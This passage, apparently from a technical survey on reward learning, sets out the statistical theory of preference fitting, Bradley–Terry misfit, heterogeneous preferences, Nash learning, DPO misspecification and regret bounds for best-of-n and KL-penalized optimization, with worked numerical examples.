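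The model class contains two functions. The first scores direct answers 1 and hedged answers 0, which is the right difference. The second scores them 2.5 and 4.5, their average ratings. The second has a mean squared error of 6.75 on the ratings, against 18 for the first, so pointwise fitting selects it and scores hedged answers higher. Pairwise fitting selects the first if at least one prompt has an answer of each kind.

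Lee and colleagues bound the squared error in the fitted rewards after subtracting each prompt's average. They assume that the class can represent the differences between responses, though perhaps not the prompt's own effect on the ratings. Up to constants and logarithms, their bounds contain these terms:

| Model class | Error term | Fitting ratings | Fitting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Bias | ε | 0 |
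| Finite | Variance | (F² + F·M)/m + v/N | F²/m + (v + F·M)/N |
| Linear | Bias | ε, plus terms that shrink with more prompts | 0 |
| Linear | Variance | v·d/N + M²·a²·d/N² | v·d′/N + M²·a′²·d′/N² |

Here ε is the lowest mean squared error (6.75 in the example) the class can reach on the true average ratings. F is the largest score in the class, M is the largest rating, and v is the variance of the noise. There are m prompts and N ratings in total. A linear model has d features, which vary in d′ independent directions among responses to the same prompt. The numbers a and a′ measure how extreme the features and their differences can be.

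Fitting differences removes the bias, but it can increase the variance. If a feature varies in only a few responses, most pairs contain no information about it, and a′ is large. In simulations, fitting ratings did better when prompts had no effect of their own and few pairs contained responses of different quality, but fitting differences did better once the prompt effects were large enough.

Lee and colleagues also tested linear reward models on 1,000 prompts, with responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and ratings from three existing reward models. Fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three when each training prompt had at least 64 rated responses, and with 512 it reduced regret by 10% to 24%. Few developers could collect that many human ratings per prompt, so the result mainly applies when a model supplies the ratings. The pairwise loss in this theory is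 a squared error on differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss on comparisons.

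## Comparisons that no single score can explain

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each preference are a difference of two scores, so around any three responses they must sum to zero:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

Real preferences can break this rule without forming a cycle. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each 73% of the time. All three log-odds are then 1. The order is a, b, c, but the sum around the triangle is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores fit. Scores that matched the first two win rates would predict that people prefer a to c 88% of the time.

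A least-squares fit that weights the pairs equally spreads the discrepancy evenly, changing each log-odds value by 1/3. The fitted scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so the gaps are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The logistic loss, whose minimizer is the KL projection described earlier, gives almost the same gaps (0.68, 0.68 and 1.37). With either loss, the model ranks every pair correctly but gets every win rate wrong.

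### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the sum around a triangle its curl. They prove that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model if and only if the curl is zero for almost every triple of responses. The identity above shows that preferences that fit the model have zero curl. To prove the converse, we can fix any response c and define r(y) as the log-odds of preferring y to c. If the curl is zero, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ equal r(y) − r(y′).

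Their measure of misfit, the triangle-curl I, is the average squared curl of three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. If a, b and c are equally common, the three draws are all different 2/9 of the time. The curl is zero whenever two draws are the same, so I = 2/9.

The best least-squares scores leave a mean squared error of I/3 in the log-odds. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the risk. The lowest excess logistic risk that scores can reach, compared with all functions of a pair, is therefore at most

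I/24 + approximation term,

where the approximation term is zero if the model class contains the best least-squares scores. If all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, the curvature is at least δ², and the excess risk is at least δ²·I/6. In the example, the upper bound is 0.0093, the lower bound with δ = 0.2 is 0.0015, and the lowest excess risk is 0.0074.

No network can do better than 0.0074 here, because that is the lowest value any three scores can achieve. For neural networks in general, Wills and colleagues show that the approximation term shrinks to zero as the network grows, provided the best least-squares scores vary smoothly with the input. The curl term stays the same. Their lower bound for networks also requires that the scores be capped and the win rates be bounded away from 0 and 1.

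All these bounds assume that both responses in a comparison come independently from the same distribution and that presentation order has no effect. They also require the log-odds to have a finite mean square, which excludes unanimous preferences.

A cycle is worse than the example above, because any scores must misrank at least one pair. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The curl is 3·ln 2, or about 2.08, and the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal.

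### Features that hide a cycle

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same win rates to show how the source of misfit depends on the features from which a reward model computes its scores. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, the model treats them as one response. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so the merged response ties with B. Equal scores then fit everything the model can distinguish, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison comes from the missing features. If the features distinguish all three responses, the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it comes from the cycle.

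Dong and colleagues show that the excess loss is, in general, the sum of two KL divergences. The representation error measures how far the true win rates are from their averages over responses that the features cannot distinguish. The aggregation error measures how far those averages are from the model's predictions. Richer features reduce the representation error, but they can expose cycles that increase the aggregation error. Dong and colleagues observed both trends in data on people's preferences for jokes and for types of sushi.

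They also report that the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and conclude that the richest representation can be suboptimal. But when the richer features include the poorer ones, the best possible fit cannot have a higher loss, because the model need not use the extra features. The effect presumably comes from how they fitted or restricted the scores.

### Average win rates instead of average rewards

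Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the earlier result for equally frequent comparisons still holds when people disagree. Scores fitted with the logistic loss rank responses by total wins, or equivalently by average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. Each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards below.

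| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 51.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.2% |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and narrowly beats both of the others (50.2% against response 1 and 52.0% against response 3). But response 1 has the highest average win rate, so the reward model ranks it first. Type B's strong preference for response 2 has little effect on the ranking, because a 5-point lead over response 3 already wins 99% of type B's choices and a larger lead could add almost nothing.

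Response 2 comes first, however, if developers sample responses 1 and 2 equally often and response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the sample. Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity to sampling in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using rewards estimated from the answers. Changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

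Annotators can exploit the rule too. If type B users always claimed to prefer response 3 to response 1, response 3 would rank first under equal sampling, and type B users would get a reward of 4 instead of 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, whatever loss it uses, can always recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, 80% of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose everyone always chooses the response they like better, and leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to each high-income student. The comparisons look the same whether mentioning it is worth 2 points or 10 to each low-income student. But mentioning it lowers the average reward by 0.4 points in the first case and raises it by 1.2 in the second.

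Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous link function, including the Bradley–Terry model's. The average can still be recovered in special cases. For instance, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if individuals' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, across populations, of the best permitted policy's average utility to the trained policy's average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b·(u(y) − u(y′))), where b is written β in the paper. If people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of cases, b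 is about 4.6.

With one comparison per person, however many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

which is 2.34 at b = 4.6. To see why, suppose about 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for the others. But because σ flattens out, a gap of 1 moves a person's choice probability by 49 percentage points and a gap of 0.1 moves it by 11. The two groups cancel, every comparison is a coin flip, and the data contain no clue about which response is special. With many responses, a guess will almost always be wrong.

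Choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward can be worse. Without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the chosen policy's distortion is at most D², or 5.5 at b = 4.6. For large b, the distortion is at least about b, which is about twice D.

With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in b. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C that the reference policy almost never gives. 96.5% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 3.5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 4.4% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.3%, so B gets a higher score than A. The KL limit prevents the policy from giving C often, so the optimized policy gives B, which has an average utility of 0.035, compared with 0.21 for A. For a similar population at b = 10, average utility is lower by a factor of about 500.

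This construction needs compared responses that differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the reference policy generates the compared responses.

### Which target?

In the two-type example, a reward model that ranks response 1 first may be right or wrong, depending on what its developers want. Response 2 has the highest average reward, and response 1 has the highest average win rate. Response 3 is best for whichever type fares worse, since both types get at least 4 from it. Surrogate theory can show whether a loss is consistent for one of these targets, but not which target to choose. The logistic loss is already right for average win rate under equal sampling. Shirali and colleagues, who favour average reward, call the choice of target a social and policy question.

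They do offer a technical argument for averages. Adding 3 to all of type B's rewards would leave every choice and the ranking by average reward unchanged, but would make response 1 best for the worse-off type.

Averaging people's rewards also has a weakness, because it requires a common unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, that unit comes from how consistently people choose, so a careless annotator appears to have small rewards and counts for less in the average.

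### A distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement visible. Their target is the range of utilities that a response has for different people or by different criteria. One version of their model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that people prefer y to y′ with probability

Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′))/√(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version gives each response a probability for each of several utility levels.

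They tested both on a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the pairs scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the utility-level model reduced this to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by that model's mean gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from ranking disputed responses lower.

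Being cautious in this way means no longer maximizing the average, and it may mean rejecting a response that most people love and a few hate. The model also treats the utilities of two responses as independent, so it does not capture whether the people who like one also like the other. The impossibility result also still applies, because anonymous comparisons do not reveal whether the Pell Grant information is worth 2 points or 10.

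### Recording who answered

Shirali and colleagues keep the average reward as the target and give up anonymity. Two labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction. The pooled win rate is roughly

σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·v,

where m is the average reward gap and v is its variance across people. Ordinary training ignores the second term. Pairs of labels from the same person make it possible to estimate v, because they show how much individual win probabilities vary.

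An exact method needs a label from every type on every pair. If the types choose independently, then when they all agree, the odds that they prefer y to y′ are the product of their individual odds. The log of these odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps, which is the number of types times the average gap. Training only on unanimous pairs therefore recovers the average reward.

Using only the pairs on which the types agree can discard most of the data. In the two-type example, the two types agree about responses 1 and 2 only 0.9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but they then have to train and store more models.

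In a test with three simulated types of annotator who preferred different response lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers got those labels by redrawing the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be difficult with real people.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. This model can represent preference cycles. The target is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other permitted policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preferred response wins.

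In their example, 30% of people prefer response 2 to response 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives response 1. The equilibrium gives response 1 35% of the time, response 2 35%, and response 3 30%. A small change in the group sizes can switch the reward-maximizing policy to a different response, but changes the equilibrium only slightly.

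Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, D, with or without a KL limit. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(b·(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (b/4)·(u − v/D).

Let u be a person's utility for a response from the equilibrium policy, and v their utility for one from the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the other policy, so the left side is nonnegative on average. The equilibrium policy's average utility is therefore at least 1/D of the highest possible. Under this guarantee, unlike those for classification, the policy can fall short of the highest average utility even when training is perfect.

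Nash learning ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. It picks response 2 in the two-type example, but it leaves out the Pell Grant information because 80% of applicants prefer the response without it. It also gives developers no score for rating a response on its own. Finding the equilibrium can also be harder than maximizing a reward. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simple self-play method and modifies the updates to stabilize it.

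All these methods produce one policy for everyone. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, any such policy has an average utility of 1/2, while giving each group its favourite achieves 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that depend on which groups a user belongs to, where groups may overlap. With enough data, no fixed policy is substantially preferred to the resulting policy within any group, and each group's distortion is at most about D. The distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

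In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Developers must choose the groups before training, and any group they leave out gets no guarantee of its own. The system also needs a record of which groups each user belongs to when it responds.

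## Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model or new responses during training. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found it at least as effective as reinforcement learning. The target is still the policy with the best balance of true reward and KL penalty, but the proxy is now a logistic loss on the policy's own probabilities.

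### Deriving the loss

For a reward r, the exact solution of the penalized objective is π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(β r(y))/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β)·ln(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + (1/β)·ln Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so it cancels. People therefore prefer y to y′ with probability

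σ((1/β)·[ln(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π_r(y′)/π_ref(y′))]).

DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of π_r and minimizes the logistic loss

−ln σ((1/β)·[ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The quantity (1/β)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward. At β = 10, which is 0.1 in most DPO papers, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

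The formula for π_r gives the best policy among all distributions over responses, so Rafailov and colleagues' derivation assumes "a general non-parametric policy class". A neural network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every distribution. If it cannot represent π_r, the formula no longer recovers the reward from the best policy the network can represent.

If the policy class is unrestricted and the reference policy gives every response some probability, reward functions and policies correspond one to one, provided that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt are treated as the same. DPO is then the same fitting problem as training a reward model, so whenever that training would recover the true reward, DPO's minimizer is the optimal policy for that reward.

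### Accuracy relative to the reference policy

DPO also classifies pairs, since the response with the higher implicit reward is the predicted winner. Wills and colleagues call the share of comparisons that it predicts correctly, with ties counting half, the contextual preference accuracy. They apply the standard bound for the logistic loss:

highest possible accuracy − accuracy of π ≤ √2·√(excess logistic risk).

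Both sides compare the policy with all functions of a pair. If no set of scores fits people's preferences, the excess risk may stay above zero for every policy, as in the triangle-curl example.

The implicit reward of y is higher than that of y′ exactly when

π(y)/π(y′) > π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′).

The accuracy therefore measures how often training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 10% of the time, the rejected one 30%, and other responses 60%. After training, the figures are 4%, 6% and 90%. The ratio of preferred to rejected has risen from 1/3 to 2/3, so the pair counts as correct. But the preferred response is still less likely than the rejected one, and both have lost probability to responses that nobody compared with them.

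The loss on this pair does not discourage such a shift, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, with or without an added margin like the one in SA-DPO. Only comparisons that involve the other responses could limit their share of the probability, and a dataset contains very few of the responses a language model can give.

### Squared loss and logistic loss

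This drop in probability occurs in practice. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize online posts. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell sharply, but those of the rejected summaries fell faster, so the loss kept improving. An AI judge increasingly preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's until about 2,000 steps, after which this preference collapsed.

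IPO uses a squared loss, (g − 1)², where g is the gap between the implicit rewards. Under IPO, both probabilities still fell, but only mildly, and the quality of the summaries stayed close to its peak.

The squared loss is lowest at a specific gap, but when each pair has only one label, the logistic loss keeps falling and flattens as the gap g grows. Its curvature, σ(g)·(1 − σ(g)), drops from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. Where the loss is flat, the gap can have a large error even when the excess loss is tiny.

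Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let π* be a policy in the class that gives every pair its best gap, and let π be a policy whose loss exceeds that of π* by ε. Then, averaged over prompts,

KL(π*‖π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½·e^R·Cε/c.

Here c is the lowest curvature of the loss, C measures how well the data cover the responses of π*, and R bounds how much training can change the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities. At the end of training, the average change was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. With these values for R, the factor ½·e^R is above 10³¹ for DPO and about 54 for the squared loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for the DPO run.

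The squared loss recovers the true reward only if the probability of a preference is ½ + ½·gap. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and people follow the Bradley–Terry model. The squared loss is lowest at a gap of 0.46 between the first and second responses, 0.46 between the second and third, and 0.76 between the first and third. No scores can produce all three gaps, because the first two would have to add up to the third. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the squared loss's preference model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

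The bound also requires the class to contain π*. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version for classes that contain a policy close to π*, but neither version covers a class without one.

### A counterexample with three responses

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees how much lowering the DPO loss raises the expected reward. With a restricted policy class, minimizing the loss can even reduce the expected reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected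 reward is 1.

The table shows the reward gaps that the policy can express at β = 1, which reproduces their results.

| Pair | Comparisons | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 5 | −1 | 2θ |
| B minus C | 5 | 2 | −θ |
| A minus C | 50 | 1 | θ |

A negative θ makes B, the best response, more likely. It fits the first two rows but predicts the wrong winner in the third, because this policy cannot rank B above A without also ranking C above A. Most comparisons are between A and C, and A wins 73% of those, so fitting them raises θ. The loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.40, where the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The average reward falls to about 0.895. These figures use exact win rates, so more data would not help.

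The DPO policy also has the higher contextual preference accuracy. It gets 64% of the comparisons right, while any policy with a negative θ gets 36%.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO makes the same KL projection as reward-model training, weighted by how often people compared each pair. But DPO projects onto the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. In the example, these implicit rewards lie on a line that does not contain the true rewards, even after adding a constant. The point DPO picks on the line depends on which pairs people compared.

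With ten comparisons of each pair, θ is −0.43, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rises to 1.17. DPO moves in the wrong direction only if A and C are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. If developers drew both responses from the reference policy, all three pairs would be about equally common. The failure therefore requires comparisons from another source, which is realistic because developers often reuse public datasets.

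Two-stage training avoids the problem here even with the unbalanced counts. A separate reward model can fit the true rewards exactly, up to a constant. Optimizing θ against those rewards gives θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of about 1.42. With an accurate reward model, exact optimization cannot lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because the policy could stay at the reference and incur no KL penalty.

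### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a change to the loss that lets DPO ignore the part of the reward that doesn't affect how the policy should change. Near the reference policy in the example, a small change in θ moves probability between A and B and leaves the probability of C almost unchanged. Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B, or any amount to the reward of C, therefore does not affect which way θ should move.

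AuxDPO adds such amounts to the implicit rewards and fits them along with θ. With θ = −0.5 and an extra 1.5 for both A and B, the totals are 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards. Because the fit is exact, the pair counts no longer affect the result, and the average reward is 1.20 with either set.

That is still below the 1.42 of two-stage training. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the two-stage solution when optimization pressure is weak enough to keep the policy close to the reference. At β = 1 the policy moves too far from the reference for this approximation to hold, and AuxDPO goes only half as far as it should.

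For a language model, AuxDPO fits one extra number for each response in the data. These numbers should not change the best direction for the policy's weights, and a penalty discourages those that would. But an 8-billion-parameter model has far more weights than the data have responses, so setting every extra number to zero will usually be the only way to meet this condition exactly, which would make AuxDPO the same as ordinary DPO. To prevent this, the implementation enforces the condition only loosely, one batch at a time, and adds a term that keeps the numbers away from zero, but the theorem does not cover this version.

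It nevertheless did well in their experiments. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with up to ten answer options. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes lowering the probability of preferred responses.

| Training comparisons | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
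| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Gopalan and colleagues report results for ten subjects after training a model on UltraFeedback. Training with DPO made the model less accurate in five of them, while training with AuxDPO made it more accurate in all ten. In separate tests of whether three models gave the better of two responses a higher probability, AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 comparisons.

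AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially clear when training changed only the last layer or a small set of added weights. This supports the projection explanation, since a more restricted policy class should make DPO's projection worse. However, AuxDPO's extra variables could also help by absorbing noisy labels, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The experiments also include no two-stage training, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and two-stage training on language models.

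### DPO or a separate reward model

DPO sometimes does at least as well as training a separate reward model, because the reward model can also be too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are unlimited and optimization is exact. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

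| Does the reward class contain the true reward? | Does the policy class contain the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy; two-stage training can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

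The example with A, B and C belongs in the second row. In the last row, if the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, both methods fit the same reward function to the same comparisons. The policy class then also contains the optimal policy for that reward function, so both methods return that policy.

Online DPO, which collects comparisons of the current policy's responses during training, can beat two-stage training in this last case. The new comparisons give more weight to the responses the policy now produces. They do not always help in the second row, and Shi and colleagues give an example there where online DPO still does worse than two-stage training. Their two-stage method fits its reward model only once, so the analysis does not show whether online DPO would beat a version that also collected new comparisons.

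Shi and colleagues expect the second row to be more common in practice than the third. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The optimal probability of the first token depends on every way the response could continue, so it can be a complicated function even if the reward is simple.

This also affects how much data each method needs. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of about √(k·ln(d)/n) using a practical fitting method, while DPO's error is at least about d/n, even though both methods can represent the right answer. DPO needs more data because the average over possible second tokens can involve all d features.

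The practical method has a proven advantage only when data is limited. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, √(k·ln d/n) is smaller than d/n up to about 14,000 comparisons. Beyond that, the two bounds are inconclusive about which method is better. A much slower fitting method reduces the reward model's error to about k·ln d/n, which is below d/n for any n.

In experiments with a 774-million-parameter model, Shi and colleagues fitted separate reward models and DPO's implicit rewards to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The separate reward models did better when comparisons were scarce. The researchers also restricted each class in turn by freezing part of the network, and the results matched the second and third rows of the table. For the second row, however, they gave reinforcement learning the true reward model, so that test shows the benefit of a perfect reward model, which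 developers do not have.

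## Choosing responses with a learned reward

Developers do not have the true reward, so they optimize a learned reward that approximates it. The target is the true reward of the responses that optimization selects, and the proxy is the learned reward of those responses. Developers can estimate the learned reward's average error by carefully labeling a sample of the reference policy's responses and comparing the labels with the learned scores. A small average error on the reference policy's responses may not be enough, because optimization changes which responses come up.

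### A bound for best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, a response can be selected only if it is among the n draws from the reference policy, so its probability of being selected is at most n times its probability under that policy. The reward model's average absolute error is therefore at most n times as large on selected responses as on responses drawn from the reference policy.

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned reward, and m the mean of |r̂ − r| over the reference policy's responses. Let ŷ be the winner and y* the response that the true reward would have picked from the same draws. The lost reward is

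r(y*) − r(ŷ) = [r(y*) − r̂(y*)] + [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r(ŷ)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because ŷ has the highest learned reward. The other two are at most the sizes of the errors on y* and ŷ, and each of those averages at most n·m. So

regret ≤ 2·n·m.

With m = 0.02 and n = 64, the bound is 2.56, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. We can halve it by counting the errors more carefully. If y* and ŷ are the same draw, no reward is lost. If they are different draws, their two errors add up to at most the total error of all n draws, which averages n·m = 1.28.

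The actual regret can be large too. Suppose 2% of responses are worthless but have a learned reward of 1, while the rest are worth just under 1 and the reward model scores them correctly. Then m is 0.02, but 73% of the time at least one of 64 draws is worthless and a worthless response is chosen, so the regret is about 0.73. If the model were off by 0.02 on every response, the regret would be at most 0.04.

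The two cases differ in mean squared error, s², which is 0.02 in the first and 0.0004 in the second. The same argument with squared errors gives a bound of s·√(2n), which is 1.6 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

### How large n should be

A small n limits the damage from errors in the learned reward, but the n samples may not include a good response. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n with any fixed policy π* that has a high true reward. Their measure of coverage, C, is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π*. If the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and π* gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, then C = 10.

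For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

regret ≤ C/n + s·√n.

With C = 10 and s = 0.02, the right-hand side is lowest at n = 100, where it is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and it rises to about 2 at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct problems with good coverage in which the regret grows like s·√n, so the second term is not an artefact of the proof.

They also show that no method can guarantee a regret below about s·√C, or 0.06 in this example. Best-of-n cannot always reach that level, even with the best choice of n. Its regret bound shrinks only as s^(2/3), so making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller makes the bound only 100 times smaller.

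Best-of-n comes close to the optimum if no single response is much more than C times as likely under π* as under π_ref. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, as in the example, where each correct answer is exactly ten times as likely under π* as under π_ref. Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-n still depends on coverage to some extent. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-n can match π* if n is large enough compared with these probability ratios, and that with a smaller n it fails for some rewards.

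In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead target the win rate against the reference policy and measure the learned reward's error as the share of response pairs it misorders. Best-of-n is then optimal if n is well chosen, but a large n can still do badly. If 1% of responses are bad but the reward model ranks them above all the others, it misorders only 2% of pairs, yet best-of-64 returns a bad response 47% of the time. Sriraman and Block prevent this by penalizing increases in a response's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. They also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average reward.

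### Regret under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty has a similar bound. Regret here means how far the policy π_r̂, optimized for the learned reward, falls short of π_r, optimized for the true one, when the score is true reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) · (coverage factor) · Var_ρ(r − r̂).

Here ρ is the distribution of responses on which the developers measure the error. The bound uses the variance of the error because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimized policy unchanged. Let r_t = (1 − t)·r̂ + t·r be a blend of the two rewards, and let π_t be the policy optimized for it. The coverage factor is the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all responses y and all t from 0 to 1. It is large if some π_t often gives a response that is rare under ρ.

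The proof starts from the earlier result that a policy π falls short of the optimum by KL(π‖π_r)/β. Let D = r − r̂ and

A(t) = ln Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(β r_t(y)).

The first derivative of A is β times the mean of D under π_t, and the second is β² times its variance. Writing out the KL divergence gives

KL(π_r̂‖π_r) = A(1) − A(0) − A′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·A″(t) dt.

The regret is therefore exactly

β·∫₀¹ (1 − t)·Var_{π_t}(D) dt.

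The variance under π_t is at most the coverage factor times the variance under ρ, because no response's probability under π_t exceeds its probability under ρ by more than that factor. The integral of 1 − t is 1/2, which gives the bound.

The first section's example shows how much the coverage factor matters. In it, the reference policy gives a bad response 1% of the time, and that response has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of +1. If ρ is the reference policy, as the table assumes, the variance of the error is 0.0396.

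| β | Share of bad responses | Coverage factor | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 60% | 60 | 5.9 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.6 | 19.7 | 1.45 |

The bound is informative at β = 1. At β = 5 it is about six times the actual regret, but without the coverage factor it would be 0.1, far below the actual regret.

### Where to collect labels

If the developers measured the error on an even mix of good and bad responses, the coverage factor at β = 5 would fall to 2 and the variance would rise to 1, so the bound would still be about 5. But half the labels would reveal the error, so the developers could correct the reward model before optimizing against it.

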